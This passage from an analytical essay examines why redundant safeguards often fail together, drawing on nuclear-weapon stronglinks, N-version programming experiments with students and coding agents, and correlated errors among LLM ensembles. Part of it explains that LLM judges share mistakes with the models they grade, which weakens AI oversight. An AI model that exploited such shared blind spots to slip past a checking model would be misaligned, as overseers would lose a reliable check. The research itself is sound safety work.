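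The temperature histories have to come from the same simulated fire. Suppose that in one fire in a thousand, something shields a single weaklink from the heat, and each of two stronglinks then has an independent 50% chance of failing before the weaklink. In all other fires, the weaklink fails first. Each stronglink therefore fails before the weaklink in one fire in 2,000, and multiplying the two probabilities suggests that both do so in one fire in 4 million. The correct figure is one in 4,000, because the same slow-heating weaklink lets both stronglinks fail first.

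Putting a separate weaklink beside each stronglink helps because the weapon is disabled as soon as either weaklink fails. The designer wants each weaklink to heat up together with its stronglink, but doesn't want the two stronglinks to be exposed to closely related conditions. If there is room for only one weaklink, it can be close to both stronglinks only if they are close to each other, which makes one blow more likely to damage both.

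The weaklink does not help in an accident that damages the stronglinks without heating the weaklink, unless it is also designed to fail under that kind of damage. A crash can also tear away insulation before a fire starts, changing which part heats first, so the analyst has to examine fires in both damaged and intact weapons.

### Testing, maintenance and manufacture

Some shared causes come from the people who handle the weapon. In one case on an early accident list from the Department of Defense (2023), someone switched off test equipment. This left two relays connected through the tester's indicator lights, and enough current flowed to close both. The stored firing charge then went to the detonators. The relays may have been sound, but the tester connected them in a way that the weapon's own wiring diagram would not have shown.

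Equipment for testing stronglinks could create a similar connection between two devices that are separate in normal use. Assessors therefore need to examine the weapon both on its own and with its testers, cables and handling equipment attached.

Maintenance caused another accident three days before Bunker Hill. Someone checking the security electronics at a Minuteman missile silo in South Dakota repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse, which fired a small rocket. The missile's nose section, with the warhead inside, fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the 1965 Sandia report, the recovery was the greater worry. The Air Force was ready to move the warhead without outside advice, and engineers feared that static electricity from the crane could set off a detonation. Specialists electrically isolated the warhead and lifted it out in a nylon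 net.

A recovery crew can make a mistake that affects both safety devices just after an accident has weakened them. Sandia's report recommended that the weapons laboratories respond to any sign of trouble, even without being asked.

Manufacturing faults are harder to find because the tests that would reveal them often destroy the part. Donnell describes special markings for safety-critical features, tighter control of design changes, checks on materials and processes, and destructive tests on samples from the stockpile. Small samples can easily miss a fault. If 5% of weapons had the same flaw in both stronglinks, testing ten weapons would have only about a 40% chance of finding it, even if the test always revealed the flaw when present. The cracked ferrite that Kenderdine reported shows that such faults are a practical concern, because both devices in a pair of magnetic stronglinks use ferrite.

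Having two people inspect each part is less of a safeguard if the inspectors rely on each other. Suppose a careful inspector working alone misses one fault in 20. Two working independently would both miss one in 400. But suppose the first takes less care because a colleague will check the work, and misses one in ten. If the second trusts the first and overlooks half of those, one fault in 20 gets past both, the same as with one careful inspector working alone.

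Mistakes can get past everyone involved. In 2007, according to the National Security Archive, the Air Force mistakenly sent six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base to Barksdale Air Force Base and left them there unguarded for hours. Better stronglinks would not have prevented this. Before counting two inspections as independent, an assessor should ask whether the second inspector knew the first one's result, used the same checklist or had enough time to repeat the work.

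A backup can also encourage people to take more risk. Crews who know that a weapon has two stronglinks might handle it less carefully, and commanders might accept more dangerous operations. The airborne alerts of the 1960s may be an example. Officials had described an accidental nuclear detonation as extremely unlikely, and Strategic Air Command kept bombers in the air with complete weapons aboard. The main reason for the policy was military readiness, but confidence in the safety devices made it easier to defend.

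Walske's one-in-a-million limit would not reflect this kind of risk-taking, because it applies after an accident has occurred. If confidence in two stronglinks led to twice as many accidents of the same severity, each accident could still meet the limit while the country's total risk doubled. If the extra accidents were more severe, both stronglinks would also be more likely to fail in an accident.

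## Testing the claim on independently written programs

Software engineers have also treated a backup as a reason to take less care. Some early advocates of N-version programming, in which a voter passes on the majority answer from separately written programs, argued that each version did not need to be as reliable as a program working alone. Someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

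Suppose three versions of a program each get one input in a thousand wrong. If they fail independently, their majority vote is wrong only about three times in a million, which is over 300 times better than one version alone.

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs were controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. If the two railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red. A pair like this misses only the errors that both programs make.

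### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed as a statistical test of independence. Students wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defense system, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to check whether up to 100 radar points met 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then had to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

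The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different 200 for each program, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 true-or-false outputs on each case with those of a reference program. A case counted as a failure if the program crashed or got any output wrong.

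Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Each test represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The number expected if failures were independent can be calculated from how often each program failed. The two worst programs failed 9,656 and 2,297 of the 1,000,000 tests, so they would fail together by chance on about 9,656 × 2,297 ÷ 1,000,000, or 22, tests. Adding up this product for all 351 pairs, with a small correction for tests on which more than two programs fail, gives an expected total of 126 or 127 tests, depending on rounding.

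| Programs failing on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 361 | about 0.001 |

Knight and Leveson measured the excess with a z statistic, the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of random variation). For a count of rare events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected count, here √126, or 11.2. The gap is 1,129, so z is about 100 (the published value is 100.51). A z above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

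A z of 100 rules out luck, but it does not measure how strong the dependence is, because z grows with the number of tests. The same tenfold excess in 10,000 tests would have given a z of about 10. The tenfold figure also understates the dependence because it counts a test once whether two programs failed on it or eight, although eight failing programs make 28 failing pairs. Counted by pairs, there were 4,550 coincident failures against 128 expected, about 36 times as many.

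The dependence between two programs could be almost total. One Irvine program failed only 97 tests, and one Virginia program also failed 94 of them. The Virginia program failed 0.23% of all tests but 97% of the tests that the Irvine program failed.

Some of these failures came from people making the same mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are on a line if the angle is zero, which means the other two are on the same side, or 180 degrees, which means they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail on 231 tests and another on only 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed on all 37 of the tests that the second one failed. If their failures had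 been independent, both would have failed on the same test less than once in 100 million tests on average.

Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain this. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, as the varying-difficulty rule would suggest. However, the same mistake did not always make programs fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail together on only eight tests.

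Voting still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from these data that an average program failed 698 times per million, while an average group of three, voting, failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

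### The critics and the reply

Most of the public criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three former students. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main criticism was that the students' work was too casual to count as N-version programming. Avizienis thought a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the million tests began. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published definitions, and that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. In one UCLA experiment, single programs failed on 27% of cases and groups of three failed on 20%. The comparison is rough, because that experiment may have used deliberately hard cases, but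 it gives no reason to think the 1986 programs were unusually bad.

The critics also said that a later UCLA experiment had contradicted the result. Six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages, and the researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. But counting faults does not show how often programs fail together, and voting depends on that. Many coincident failures in the 1986 programs came from faults that looked unrelated. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. Later tests of the UCLA programs uncovered five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that ordinary testing removes one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones.

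Another complaint was about scale, since the 1986 specification was six pages long and the UCLA one was 64. Both programs were small by industry standards. The UCLA specification was long partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which gave the teams less room to differ.

One critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and does not pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a reactor can but a plane in flight cannot. In their experiment the choice of definition made no difference, because voting on each of the 241 outputs separately gave identical results. The objection would not apply to a pair of stronglinks either, since energy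 gets through if both fail, even if they fail in different ways.

The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, although UCLA also used students. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. This is only one example, and professionals might share more or fewer mistakes than students do.

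Bishop raised a different doubt, that the task itself could make independent errors produce correlated failures. Many of the 15 conditions are true if any set of radar points satisfies them. If a program misjudges one set, the error shows only when no other set satisfies the condition. Suppose that errors can show on only a tenth of inputs, and that two programs independently make an internal error on 1% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs, and both visibly fail on 0.001%, which is ten times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent.

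Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred in the missile-defense programs, which may make them close to a worst case. The excess over what independence predicts may therefore differ in size on other tasks. Independence still cannot be assumed, because most programs mask some errors and a voter compares only their outputs.

### Later experiments with human programmers

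NASA sponsored a larger experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Sixty programmers from four universities produced 20 versions of a program that estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, even after some have failed. According to Bishop, the average group of three versions was only four times more reliable than a single one, largely because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same way.

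The benefit of voting also varied with the number of failed sensors. Littlewood and colleagues found that voting helped by a factor of about 64 in one operating state but only 2 in another, the state in which single programs were most reliable. In the 1986 data, by contrast, the benefit eventually rose as they discarded the worst programs one by one. It first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose unevenly, reaching 92-fold at one point. An engineer therefore cannot assume that improving each program will increase the benefit of voting, or that it will reduce it.

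Better control of the process brought better results. In a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, groups of three programs were about 13 times more reliable than single programs, or 58 times if the voting system also corrected errors. Bishop attributes this to better programs with fewer faults in common. But even careful work can leave shared causes of failure. In a project on reactor protection, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three programs, and every fault that remained came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Two of those faults each appeared in two programs.

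*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports the result most favorable to independence. In Hong Kong, 34 teams of four students wrote NASA's sensor program from a corrected specification. Thirty of the 34 programs passed all 100,000 tests. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, compared with the 63 expected from their individual failure counts if they failed independently.

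Pairs of programs differ greatly, although the total looks like independence. Programs 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with 8 expected by chance, while programs 22 and 29 never failed together, although 17 joint failures were expected.

Most of the excess coincident failures for programs 22 and 34 disappear once the tests are sorted by the state of the sensors. Both programs failed mainly when another sensor broke down during the test. Multiplying their failure rates within each sensor state and adding up the results gives an expected total of between 23 and 24 coincident failures, close to the 25 observed. The programs were nearly independent within each sensor state but dependent overall, like the two devices in the severe-accident example.

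By a direct count, the average group of three programs with voting was about 460 times more reliable than the average single program. Most of that gain depends on 30 of the 34 programs having no failures. Cai and colleagues' estimate of a 900- to 20,000-fold improvement is too high because they averaged the 57 coincident failures over the 5,984 possible groups as if each failure affected only one group, but any pair of programs belongs to 32 groups.

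All these experiments had at most a few dozen programs. Van der Meulen drew on more than 2.5 million submissions to an online programming contest and studied them in pairs, counting a pair as failing only when both programs failed. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable ones, pairing reduced failures about a hundredfold on average. If each program fails once in 10,000 inputs, independent failures would give a 10,000-fold reduction. Writing the two programs in different languages reduced failures slightly further. Butler and Finelli had warned of this difference between unreliable and reliable programs.

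### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, which is software that lets the model edit files, run programs and correct its own errors. The experiment used five harnesses and 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. Each agent received the original specification and had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million new random cases.

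Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The agents' programs were much more dependent than the students', even though their excess of joint failures was smaller, at 3.7-fold compared with tenfold.

The published counts exactly match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on ten different inputs. This pattern accounts for all 429 inputs on which more than one program failed, and for the 11,844 groups of three programs whose majority vote was never wrong.

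The 419 shared failures came from using the wrong circle to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a check that two of the 15 conditions require. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For some triangles the two circles are the same. But if the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be very large, while the smallest enclosing circle is only as wide as the distance between the two points farthest apart. The faulty programs therefore rejected some sets of points that would fit.

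Agents made this mistake in all three languages and with several harnesses. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the mistake.

One very unreliable program lowers the overall ratio of observed to expected coincidences. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 programs combined. Multiplying its failure rate by each of theirs gives about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, but the observed number stays at 429 because at least two other programs failed on each of those inputs. The observed number is then about 14 times the expected number.

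The gap between the observed failures and the number predicted by independence is even larger when counted in pairs. Eighteen programs failing on the same case make 153 failing pairs, so the 429 cases contain about 64,000 failing pairs, while independence predicts 116.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail only about 0.3 times per million, because the 115 expected coincidences average about 0.1 per pair across the 1,128 possible pairs, and a group of three contains three pairs. That would be more than a thousandfold improvement, so multiplying the programs' failure rates as if they were independent would have understated the failure rate with voting by a factor of over 400.

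| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same under independence | about 1 | 0.3 |
| Failing pairs, observed | 4,550 | about 64,000 |
| Failing pairs, expected under independence | 128 | 116 |

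The agents wrote better programs than the students on average, but the students' programs were more reliable when combined by voting. The exact figures mean little, because the two experiments used different random inputs and another set of models might not make the circle mistake. Still, 18 programs failed on the same inputs even though they varied in company, model and programming language.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting does protect against an unlucky choice of program, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst voting group failed 419 times. But none of the 11 accepted programs from one harness, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so using any one of them would have been safer than a vote among three programs picked at random.

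### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification might not be typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 large language models (LLMs) write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem.

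The researchers measured the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. As an invented example, suppose single programs completely solve 80% of problems and independence predicts 90% for a group of three. If the group solves 84%, it has realized 4 of the 10 predicted points, or 0.4 of the gain. In the experiment, groups of three realized 0.43 of the gain and groups of five 0.44. The share of problems solved rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five.

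A result of 0.43 and an error factor of 400 measure different things, although the first sounds much better. For the agents' missile-defense programs, voting removed 256 of 387 failures per million, about 0.66 of the gain that independence would have brought. So a group can deliver most of the expected benefit and still fail at hundreds of times the rate calculated by multiplication. That may be good enough for someone who only wants better software, but not for certifying a one-in-a-million figure.

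Mixing models mattered most. Three programs from one model realized only 0.27 of the gain, and five realized 0.24. Using a single language gave 0.37, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The most reliable combination of two models solved fewer problems (97%) than the best model alone (98%). Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and they ran about 30 tests per problem, too few to reveal rare failures.

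Failures were more correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Two programs failed together more often than chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise occurred because each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and the score grows with the number of tests. With the same degree of correlation as on ordinary tests, the edge cases would have scored about 3. The remaining increase is modest, but it is bad for safety, where unusual conditions matter most.

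The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Programs like these may seem diverse on one set of tests but fail together on another.

### Pairing people with language models

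Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs that fail only when both programs fail, which is closer to two stronglinks in series than a majority vote is. In this study, published in July, they compared programs from 14 models with older human-written ones from the contest archive that van der Meulen had used. The results for two of their three problems differed widely:

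| Improvement over a single program | "3n+1", each program failing once in 10,000 tests | "Factovisors", each program failing once in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168-fold | 212-fold |
| Two LLM programs | 3,345-fold | 119-fold |
| One human and one LLM program | 6,342-fold | 407-fold |
| Under independence | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

Pairs of LLM programs drawn from one pool always failed together more often than independence predicts. Mixed pairs usually did better, and in some pools they failed together less often than independence predicts. Different inputs seem to be hard for people and for models, which is the case in which Littlewood and Miller's rule favors diversity. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for the 3n+1 problem, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of those from commercial models.

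However, large ratios need careful interpretation. Pairing human programs with those from smaller, openly available models gave an improvement of over 2.9 million on the 3n+1 problem, at a point where independence would give 100,000. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because the small models' programs failed often and the human program supplied almost all of the pair's reliability. To study very reliable programs, they also had to discard the worst ones. This left pools mostly of programs with no failures, where a single remaining fault can dominate the result. They found much larger gains from mixing languages than Nogueira and colleagues did, but some of the most striking gains came from these heavily filtered pools.

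The human programs were also written before language models were in common use. Programmers who now write code with AI assistance may make mistakes more like the models' own, in which case pairing human-written programs with model-written ones would help less.

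## Testing the claim on groups of trained models

People often put the same question to several language models, called an ensemble, and combine the answers by voting or averaging. The argument for voting goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, their majority becomes more reliable as more voters join. If nine models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. For numerical estimates, averaging *n* estimates with independent errors and no common bias reduces the typical error by a factor of √*n*, so nine models would cut it to a third.

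Researchers combined image classifiers in this way well before language models, often training one design several times from different random starting points. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) extends the idea to AI safety. It proposes N-version programming with models that differ in design, training data or starting point, and claims that such ensembles make independent errors.

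### Three measures of shared error

The simplest measure is how often two models are wrong on the same item. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independence predicts that both are wrong on 1% of items. Counting how often they match is misleading, because they would also both be right on 81% of items by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a correction that researchers devised for comparing image classifiers with people:

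error consistency = (observed match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match)

Two models "match" on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is zero when they match only as often as independence predicts. The ordinary correlation between the two models' records of right and wrong answers is also zero at chance level.

Another measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time on questions with four options, and a ninth of the time on questions with ten. This measure matters for a vote, because wrong answers win only if they agree. But it doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

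For numerical answers, researchers correlate the errors themselves, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Independent errors have a correlation of zero. But when forecasters predict yes-or-no events, their errors can correlate even if their forecasts are independent, because both errors are measured against the same outcome, scored as 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters independently give random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors correlate at 0.86, because both forecasts are far too low when the event happens and far too high when it doesn't.

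### More accurate models agree more in their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards and on a hiring task in which models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions:

| Dataset | Models | Items | Shared error | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 12.7% |
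| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 résumé–job pairs | Correlation of about 0.65 with human ratings as the standard | 0 |

Every pair of models on the HuggingFace leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how each characteristic of a pair affects its agreement, holding the others constant. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, the same company added only 2.2 points, and in the résumé data its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

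Accuracy was related to agreement on wrong answers in all three datasets. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, this agreement rose by about 5 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 on Helm. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each band. Their evidence partly overlaps with these results, since they also used the HuggingFace leaderboard.

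Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. Suppose a test has four options per question and its key is wrong on 5% of questions. Two accurate models will both give the true answer to those questions, which will count as a shared mistake. If the models' true error rate is 35% and their errors are independent and random, they will appear to agree on about 39% of their joint errors. At a true error rate of 5%, they will appear to agree on about 91%, although their real mistakes are no more alike. Careless human ratings of résumés can cause the same problem.

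Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. A judge that shares a model's mistakes is like a second stronglink with the same design flaw as the first.

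### A majority vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst got 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, which was worse than four of the models on their own.

The majority vote still beat the average model, which got about 75% right. But if models with these scores had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right more than 98% of the time, so the weakness of the individual models can't explain the result by itself.

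Manrique and colleagues report that models answering a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How far this exceeds chance is hard to say. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models picking wrong options at random would already average 67%, and a question that only one model failed would always count as 100%.

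They also note that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, and conclude that the group had the answer but no vote could recover it. However, if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The gap between 98.4% and 84.3% is therefore poor evidence of knowledge that a better voting method could use.

### How many independent models a group is worth

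*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known but were not given to the models. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Some outcomes might have been in the training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions on which all three models were very confident and right, and the mean was 0.78.

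A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into a number of independent models. If *n* models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

For independent models, it would be σ² ÷ *n*. The group is therefore worth

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. For the three forecasters, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. As more models join, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ *r*, so even a hundred forecasters with this correlation would be worth only 1.3.

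The formula assumes that the models' errors are about equally large, that all pairs are about equally correlated and that the group takes a simple average, so it is only a rough guide for a majority vote. It also leaves out any bias that the models share. Spiro's three models all leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging cannot remove that bias.

Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise. Averaging the models does add little, but this doesn't show that they reason alike, because the errors of the two random forecasters correlated even more strongly. Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Unpredictability doesn't explain all of it, because the Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was about half that of the best model, although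 the crowd had the advantage of following the news as it came in.

The effective number of models has to be calculated from their errors rather than their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an effective number of 1.6 for five models, based on how often their answers coincided. By this method, five perfect models would score 1 even though they never made a mistake, because they would always give the same answers.

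*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%), while Kohli calculated that independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the combined vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

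All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. Nine judges choosing at random between the two wrong answers would all match once in 256 times. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and measured each error in powers of ten. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. The average error accounted for about 91% of the variation. Once the question was known, one answer's error gave no information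 about another's. This is the same conditional independence as in the severe-accident example, with questions in place of accidents.

Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Using different models helped somewhat, because their errors correlated less:

| Group | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit as members join |
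|---|---|---|---|
| 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 30 estimates from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |

An effective number close to the actual number does not justify multiplying failure probabilities. If two items each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *r*, both fail with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.001 and *r* is only 0.01, the pair counts as 1.98 independent items when averaging, but both fail about 11 times in a million, compared with the once in a million that multiplying predicts.

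### Why adding members stops helping

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe shared errors with a Gaussian copula, a method of linking separate probabilities through hidden bell-curve variables. In its simplest form, where all pairs are equally correlated, it works like this:

1. Each question has a hidden score U, drawn from a bell curve, that is the same for every model. A low score means that the question tends to mislead them all.
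2. Each model also draws a private score ξ for that question, independent of the others.
3. The model's total is √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ, where ρ sets how much the shared score counts.
4. The model is wrong if its total falls below a cutoff *c*, chosen to give the right overall error rate.

This is the varying-difficulty rule with one particular pattern of difficulty. In a very large group, the private scores cancel out but the shared one does not. When U is below *c* ÷ √ρ, each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong. The group's error rate therefore can't fall below the chance of drawing such a question.

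For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with ρ at 0.55, majority voting gives these error rates:

| Models voting | Error rate if independent | Error rate with ρ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 12.8% |

In this case, the first four extra members provide nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the answers can get below the floor.

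The value of 0.55 is the average ρ for 12 models on medical questions. The copula was fitted to how often each pair of models failed together, so it was guaranteed to match those rates. A better test was how often three or more models failed at once, and the simulated errors also closely resembled the real ones there. On movie reviews, where the models were more than 90% accurate, the average ρ was 0.90.

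The hidden correlation ρ is larger than the correlation between the errors themselves. At an error rate of 20%, a ρ of 0.55 gives an error correlation of about 0.33. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the same ρ gives an error correlation of only about 0.07, but two models would still fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Joint failures could be even more common than this, because dependence in a Gaussian copula fades as failures become rarer, while dependence from a real shared cause, such as a missing document or a power failure, may not. The fit on medical questions came from models that were wrong at least 17% of the time, so it gives little support for estimates at error rates as low as one in a thousand.

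### Where the shared errors come from

Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause. Spiro suggests it, along with similar fine-tuning on human feedback and the models' shared transformer design, but did not test any of them. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' biases across five topics closely resembled the models' biases, as they might if the models had picked them up from human writing. But with only five topics, the resemblance could easily be due to chance.

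The evidence on shared lineage is better but mixed. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. On the main benchmark, errors correlated at 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. Turkmen and colleagues found a wider gap on medical questions, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them. But among Kohli's judges, the gap was less than 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from two different companies. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. Shared lineage seems to increase a correlation that is already high between unrelated models.

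Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether two models share a lineage. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Manrique and colleagues argue that ability matters more than lineage, because the strongest models in their study grouped together regardless of which company made them. But they grouped models by how often their answers matched. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time will match on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so strong models would have grouped together anyway.

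Question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on the answer, explains only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independence predicted. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the 100 human labelers disagreed, which accounted for about 7% of the gap. Using ten groups accounted for 13.5%. However, some questions may be easy for people but hard for nearly every model, and this method would miss them.

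Many models choose some of the same wrong answers. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although it was the right answer for only a sixth of the sentence pairs. In the law test, models tended to choose more specific answers over options such as "none of the above".

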